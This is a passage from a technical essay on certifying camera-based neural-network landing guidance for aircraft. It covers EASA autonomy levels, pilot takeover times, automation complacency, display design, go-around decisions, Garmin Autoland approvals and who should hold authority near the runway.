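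| Camera moved on the aircraft | Lens calibration, runway database | Mounting angles, height above the wheels, visibility of the runway in the flare, network results from the new viewpoint |
| New processor | Weights, test images | Comparison of trained and converted network, processing delay under full load |

A new sensor affects both the geometry and the network. If a camera with a 25 mm lens gets a sensor with 2.74-micrometre pixels instead of 3.4-micrometre ones, the runway appears 24% wider in pixels. Software that still used the old focal length in pixels would place an aircraft 1,000 metres away at about 806 metres. That mistake is easy to find on the first test flight. The network's response to different noise, colours and exposure is harder to test, because the company's recorded approaches come from the old camera. Engineers can alter images from the old sensor to imitate the new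 one, but they need real images from the new one to check the imitation.

Frequent updates make this worse. Avionics News (2023) reported that Daedalean sent each frozen version of its network to partners and issued new releases several times a year. This is sensible for product development, but even the easiest claim in the earlier table of flight tests needs ten months of flying by one aircraft. A company that released a version every three months would replace each one before completing that record.

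A developer could test each new version of the network by replaying old recordings through it, but a bad version may eventually pass by luck. If ten unacceptable versions each take an independent test with a 5% chance of passing wrongly, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Engineers who reuse one set of recordings can also unintentionally adjust the network to it, which is another reason to set some aside for the final test of each version.

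A frozen network can also become outdated when its surroundings change. If an airport installs new lights or repaints its markings, the measured accuracy may no longer apply there. EASA's September paper asks how an applicant will detect falling performance and data drift after deployment. For a runway camera, recordings from ordinary landings could answer this, if the company reviews them airport by airport and stops using the camera at any runway where errors grow.

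## Where a human must still supervise or decide

In the Daedalean study, wrong guidance given without a warning is a major failure if a pilot is watching and catastrophic if nobody is. A company can therefore reduce the evidence it needs by assuming the pilot will notice. Whether that assumption is fair depends on what the pilot can see and how many seconds are left to react.

### EASA's levels and where a landing camera fits

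In its September paper, EASA sorts AI systems into four levels by how much authority people give them. At Level 0, the system processes information in the background, without dealing directly with a user. At Level 1, it helps a person who makes and carries out every decision. At Level 2, it can act on its own, but a person oversees it and can override it at any time. At Level 3, it works with limited human intervention or none.

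The concept paper that EASA proposed in June adds Level 3. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog summary of the paper's opening chapters, a person at Level 3A watches from a distance and can step in when the system raises an alert. Level 3B involves no human. In older EASA wording, which Aviation Week's *Certifying Artificial Intelligence Is Key To Automating Air Mobility* reported, the test was whether a person could override the system.

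A landing camera could operate at any level from 1 to 3B:

| Use | Level | Who detects a fault | Who acts | Evidence needed in place of the pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display only, pilot flies | 1 | Pilot, by looking outside | Pilot | Little, but trials must show that pilots notice wrong guidance |
| Camera steers through the autopilot, pilot watches | 2 | Automatic monitor, and the pilot while there is time | Pilot | Measured detection and takeover times, and a monitor for the last 200 feet |
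| Aircraft lands itself, remote person on call | 3A | Automatic monitor | Remote person, if time allows | Response times that include the radio link, and safe behaviour if the link fails |
| Aircraft lands itself, nobody on call | 3B | Automatic monitor | Aircraft | The monitor's miss rate, another source of guidance, and tests of the automatic decision to land or go around |

According to the blog summary, EASA would also allow "delegated oversight" at Level 3, in which an independent system supervises instead of a human. For a landing camera, that system is the automatic monitor, and it would need the same proof of independence.

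### The two uses in the FAA and Daedalean study

Balduzzi and colleagues describe one use at each end of this range. In the first, the display highlights every suitable runway in the camera image and the pilot selects one. The system matches the selected runway to the database and shows guidance much as an ILS would. The guidance stops 0.3 nautical miles before the threshold, so every landing includes a planned handover, in daylight and with the runway in view.

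In the second use, the flight plan specifies the runway and another system brings the aircraft to the approach. The camera system then sends position, deviations and uncertainties straight to the flight computer. Both uses include a point at which the pilot (in the first use) or the aircraft (in the second) must decide whether to land or abort.

The engineers place the second use at "Levels 2 to 3", although no human is in the loop. Under EASA's current definitions it belongs at Level 3B, because Level 2 requires someone who can override the system. Neither use covers the arrangement an airline would probably try first, in which the camera steers the aircraft through the autopilot while the pilots watch.

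Paul and colleagues do consider that arrangement, for steering along the runway after touchdown. They treat failure as catastrophic both in the version where a human can override the autopilot and in the version with no human. That is the more cautious choice, and it is supported by how little time a human would have to intervene. An airliner whose path points 2 degrees away from the centreline just after touchdown reaches the runway edge in about 7 seconds.

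### How much time the pilot has

An aircraft at 67 metres a second (130 knots) on a three-degree path descends at:

67 × tan 3° ≈ 3.5 metres per second

The table gives the time left if nothing changes. The last column shows how clearly the pilot could see a sideways error of 6.5 metres, the largest undetected error that the earlier estimate allowed. The painted centreline looks vertical to a pilot who is aligned with it, but leans if the pilot is off to one side, by an angle whose tangent is the offset divided by the height of the pilot's eyes above the runway.

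| Height | Time to the runway | Lean of the centreline |
|---|---|---|
| 500 feet | 43 s | 2° |
| 200 feet | 17 s | 6° |
| 100 feet | 9 s | 12° |
| 50 feet | 4 s | 23° |

The error becomes obvious only when little time remains to correct it. At 500 feet, a lean of 2 degrees is easy to miss, especially in a crosswind with the nose pointing to one side. At 50 feet, the lean is obvious, but the aircraft is 4 seconds from the ground. A normal flare would extend that to about 9 seconds. If the camera's height estimate is wrong, however, the flare may come late or not at all.

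Published response times vary widely, partly because they start from different moments:

| Situation | Response time | Height lost at 3.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| FAA test convention for an autopilot fault on approach, counted from when the pilot recognises it | 1 s | 12 feet |
| Drivers asked to take over an automated car, watching the road (median) | 4.6 s | 53 feet |
| The same drivers while reading (median) | 6.1 s | 70 feet |
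| FAA figure for seeing another aircraft and avoiding it | 12.5 s | 144 feet |

The driver figures come from *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017), a simulator experiment in which individual times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. The drivers were under no time pressure, so pilots on short final should react faster. But the drivers were responding to a clear request to take over, which a pilot would not get if the guidance went wrong without warning.

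The FAA's collision-avoidance figure of 12.5 seconds is closer to that case, because nothing prompts the pilot. It includes 5 seconds to realise that the two aircraft are on a collision course, 4 seconds to decide what to do, and less than half a second to move the controls. The one-second convention leaves out the slowest part of the response, noticing that something is wrong.

Stopping the descent takes more height. If the pilot pulls up with an extra 0.2 g, the aircraft sinks another 10 feet or so before it levels off. A pilot who needs 6.1 seconds therefore needs about 80 feet in all, which is available at 200 feet but not at 50. A pilot who takes 12.5 seconds from 200 feet recovers at about 50 feet, with little to spare. (The FAA's figure already includes 2 seconds for the aircraft to respond.)

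None of these numbers comes from pilots supervising a landing camera. A company that wants to count the pilot as a safeguard would have to test crews on this task in a simulator, introducing small, unannounced errors at different heights and recording how many they catch. Crews who know that an error is coming will look for it, so most runs should contain no errors.

### Why attentive people miss faults

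People find it hard to keep watching a monitor that rarely reports anything. In a 1993 laboratory study, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had volunteers supervise an automated engine display while doing two other tasks. The volunteers caught 82% of the automation's failures when its reliability varied, but only about 33% when it stayed constant. They were not airline pilots, and the automation failed far more often than it would in a certified aircraft. A pilot might never see a failure in a whole career, which should make one harder to notice.

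Even at the higher figure, a human supervisor adds little protection. Catching 82% of dangerous errors makes the uncaught ones about 5.6 times rarer, and catching a third makes them 1.5 times rarer. The automatic monitor in the airliner budget made them 1,000 times rarer. If a pilot who catches nine in ten replaced that monitor, the camera could be allowed a dangerous error only once in 200 million landings, instead of once in 2 million.

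Accidents also show that pilots can fail to catch an automation error in time. On a Turkish Airlines approach to Amsterdam in February 2009, a faulty radio altimeter showed a height of −8 feet when the aircraft was at nearly 2,000 feet, and the automatic throttle closed as if the aircraft were landing. The falling speed was on the cockpit displays throughout, but none of the three pilots corrected it until the stall warning sounded at about 460 feet. The aircraft crashed short of the runway and nine people died.

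Crews who notice a problem also may not act on it. The Flight Safety Foundation reported in 2017 that crews go around on only about 3% of approaches outside their airline's own limits for speed, height or alignment. Most of those landings end safely, so crews learn that continuing works. They would be tempted to reason the same way if a camera gave slightly wrong guidance on a clear day.

EASA's September paper recognises both over-trust and under-trust, and warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough by itself. Frequent false alarms produce under-trust. A crew that has seen 20 warnings, all false, has good reason to hesitate at the next one, and hesitating uses up part of the 17 seconds.

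### What a pilot in cloud can check

A visible-light camera should not detect a runway in cloud, and the system should then withdraw its guidance. If the network instead detects a false runway, the pilot cannot catch the error by looking outside, because the cloud also hides the real runway from the pilot.

An infrared camera that worked as intended would detect the runway before the pilot could see it, so for part of the approach the crew would be following guidance they could not check by eye. That may still be worthwhile, but the safety case cannot rely on that check until the runway comes into view.

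The pilot can still detect large errors with the other instruments. On a three-degree path, the aircraft should be about 320 feet higher for each nautical mile from the touchdown point, so the pilot can detect a badly wrong slope by checking height against distance. Small errors are harder to notice. Where there is an ILS, a 6.5-metre sideways error at 200 feet moves the localizer needle by about a twentieth of its full deflection, which a busy pilot would probably take for normal wandering. A computer can find the difference by subtracting the vision and ILS positions, provided both are accurate enough, so it should make the comparison and give the pilot the result.

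### What a display must show

Balduzzi and colleagues exclude symbols and the design of the pilot's interface from their study. This is a considerable gap because their hazard grades depend on pilots noticing errors through that interface or through the window.

The outline on the prototype's display lets a pilot see at once if the network has mistaken a river for the runway or picked the wrong parallel runway. But the outline still fits the runway if the database gives the wrong width or the camera has shifted on its mounting, so the pilot cannot detect those errors by looking at it.

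To catch those errors, the display needs information from outside the camera system. The most useful item would be the difference between the camera system's position estimate and another instrument's, shown in metres next to the alert limit. The display should also name the selected runway so the pilot can check it against the air traffic control clearance. It must distinguish guidance based on a current image from extrapolated guidance, because the two look identical if the needle keeps moving smoothly.

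EASA's March 2024 concept paper includes "appropriate timing" in its definition of explainability, along with the right level of detail. At 1,000 feet, a pilot has time to consider the cause of an 8-metre disagreement. At 150 feet, the system should convey the same information as a spoken instruction to go around. Showing the network's confidence as a percentage would be little use at either height, because pilots haven't been trained to judge whether 94% is good.

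Guidance displays can keep pilots from noticing hazards outside. In a 1980 NASA simulator study, eight pilots landed with flight guidance projected onto their view ahead, and two did not notice an aircraft standing on the runway. A company should therefore test whether pilots using its display still notice hazards outside, as well as whether they follow the guidance accurately.

### When going around is safe

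For most faults found early, climbing away is the right response. The crew can do it without knowing exactly where the runway is, and above 200 feet they usually have enough height even if they react slowly. The argument for a supervised camera system depends largely on this, because the pilot only has to notice that something is wrong and climb, without diagnosing the error or taking over a precise landing.

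Pilots can notice an error and choose a sensible response within seconds, and still be too late. In November 2011, a Singapore Airlines Boeing 777 was making an automatic landing at Munich when a departing aircraft disturbed the localizer signal. The 777 drifted left just above the runway. The crew pressed the go-around switch within seconds, but the wheels were already touching the runway, and the automatic go-around does not engage on the ground. The aircraft ran off the left side of the runway, then swung back across it and stopped on the grass on the right. Nobody was hurt.

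Once the pilots have selected reverse thrust, airlines generally require them to stop the aircraft rather than take off again, because an engine may not return to forward thrust in time. From then on, only steering and braking can correct a camera error.

Going around also uses fuel and requires a safe path away from the runway. An aircraft that has diverted twice may have enough fuel for only one more approach. At an airport among hills, the crew needs reliable guidance for the climb, which a camera pointed at the runway cannot provide once the runway is beneath the nose. This matters most when the camera is replacing jammed satellite navigation, because the published climb path may depend on the same satellites. The company would have to show, for each such runway, that inertial sensors or ground beacons can keep the aircraft clear of terrain.

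With no pilot aboard, the aircraft's computer must make the decision by weighing the suspected camera error against the fuel, the weather and the state of the engines. Tests of the runway network provide no evidence about how well the computer does this.

### Garmin Autoland, a certified system with nobody flying

Regulators have already approved aircraft that can land without a pilot's help. Garmin Autoland, first certified in 2020, takes over when the pilot cannot fly. It follows a satellite-guided approach with SBAS corrections, takes attitude and airspeed from conventional sensors, and uses a radio altimeter for the flare.

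The autoland system in the Pilatus PC-12 PRO starts when it detects that the pilot is inactive or when someone presses a button (Ryan, 2026, *PC-12 PRO Autoland Gains FAA, EASA Approval*). It chooses an airport using weather, terrain and fuel, communicates with air traffic control, lands the aircraft, stops it and shuts down the engine. The FAA and EASA approved the system for this aircraft in September 2026.

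Two other approvals came within about five weeks of it. *Embraer Phenom 300EV certifié avec le système Garmin Emergency Autoland* (Dagouret, 2026) reports that Embraer's Phenom 300EV received certificates from Brazil, the United States and Europe. Embraer had to develop a new controller for automatic braking and electronic steering, which shows how much an automatic landing requires beyond navigation. *FAA Certifies Garmin Autoland For Epic E1000 AX Turboprop* (Comoglio, 2026) reports that the FAA approved the system for the Epic E1000 AX on 30 September.

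Emergency use changes the risk comparison. If the only pilot is unconscious, the alternative to an imperfect automatic landing is usually a fatal crash. Aviation doctors often work with an acceptable incapacitation risk of 1% a year, which is about 1.1 per million hours. The PC-12 PRO weighs more than 6,000 pounds, so the guideline for a catastrophic failure is one in 100 million flight hours. Dividing this by the incapacitation rate gives:

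10⁻⁸ / (1.1 × 10⁻⁶) ≈ 0.009

By this calculation, the emergency landing could fail about once in 110 attempts. This figure illustrates the effect of rare use and is not the one regulators used. About 330 independent test landings without a failure would support a claim of that reliability with 95% confidence, compared with 6 million for an airliner that lands by camera every day.

The calculation holds only if the system stays off when the pilot is well. An unwanted activation turns a normal flight into an emergency landing, so the pilot must be able to cancel it. The company also needs separate evidence of how often unwanted activations happen.

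Pilots who are able to fly may still leave an emergency landing system in control, as happened in the first complete emergency use of Autoland. On 20 December 2025, a Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado. Autoland engaged automatically, broadcast by radio that the pilot was incapacitated, and landed the aircraft at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver. According to the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, both pilots had put on oxygen masks and were able to fly. They chose to leave the system engaged and monitor it because of the cloud, icing and mountains, and because they did not know why the pressure had failed. One success is little evidence of reliability, but it does show that an emergency system needs to give good information to healthy pilots too, because they may end up supervising it.

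Learned vision systems might first be used autonomously in such emergencies, particularly where jamming has removed the satellite signal that Autoland needs. Paul and colleagues give pilot incapacitation as one reason for their system and cite Helios Airways Flight 522, which ran out of fuel and crashed in 2005 after its crew lost consciousness. According to the blog summary, EASA's June proposal would lower the required assurance by one level for a system that clearly makes flying safer. The reduction would not apply to the most catastrophic failures, so it may not help with the landing itself.

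### What the research on smaller crews found

Manufacturers have also proposed airliners with fewer pilots at the controls. EASA commissioned research on two versions: a single pilot flying the cruise while the other rests, and a single pilot for the whole flight. The researchers reported in 2025 that, with present cockpits, they could not sufficiently demonstrate the same level of safety as with two pilots. Their concerns included incapacitation, fatigue, a resting pilot who is still drowsy when called back, and the loss of one pilot checking the other.

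The proposal to let one pilot rest during the cruise would still have kept both pilots in their seats for landing. If the evidence is insufficient for one pilot to fly the cruise, where a crew often has minutes to respond, a landing camera alone cannot justify removing a pilot from the approach. The camera could take over some of the second pilot's position checks, but it could not tell whether the remaining pilot had fallen ill, question a misheard clearance or manage an engine failure.

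### Who should have authority in the last seconds

Conventional autoland already limits how much pilots must do near the ground. For systems designed to keep working after a failure, the manufacturer sets an *alert height*, typically between 100 and 200 feet. If part of the redundant equipment fails above that height, the crew goes around. If it fails below, the aircraft continues the landing automatically, because the remaining equipment can finish it more safely than a surprised pilot could.

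The response times are a reason to apply the same rule to a camera. Below about 200 feet, a pilot will probably catch only large errors, and an abrupt correction near the runway can cause a crash that the original error would not have caused. A camera system could use the rule only if another source of guidance is available to complete the landing when the monitor rejects the camera. Many small airports have no such source, so the pilot there needs to have the runway in view and be ready to land by hand.

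The best argument for keeping the pilot involved is that a pilot can notice hazards other than navigation errors. In February 2025, a Southwest Airlines crew landing at Chicago Midway climbed away just above the runway because a business jet was crossing it. A camera system that only measures the runway's edges would have continued the landing. Pilots miss some of these hazards too, but keeping them involved is still better than relying on a system that cannot detect any. At Tokyo's Haneda airport in January 2024, the crew of a landing Airbus A350 did not see a coast guard aircraft on the dark runway, and the collision killed five of the six people aboard the coast guard aircraft.

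The pilot should be able to go around until touchdown, but the safety case should not count on the pilot to catch a camera error in the last 200 feet. A company that wants to remove the pilot has to replace both the pilot's check on navigation and the pilot's watch for aircraft, vehicles and debris on the runway. A good monitor might take over the navigation check, but watching the runway is a separate function that would need its own operating limits, test images and failure rate.
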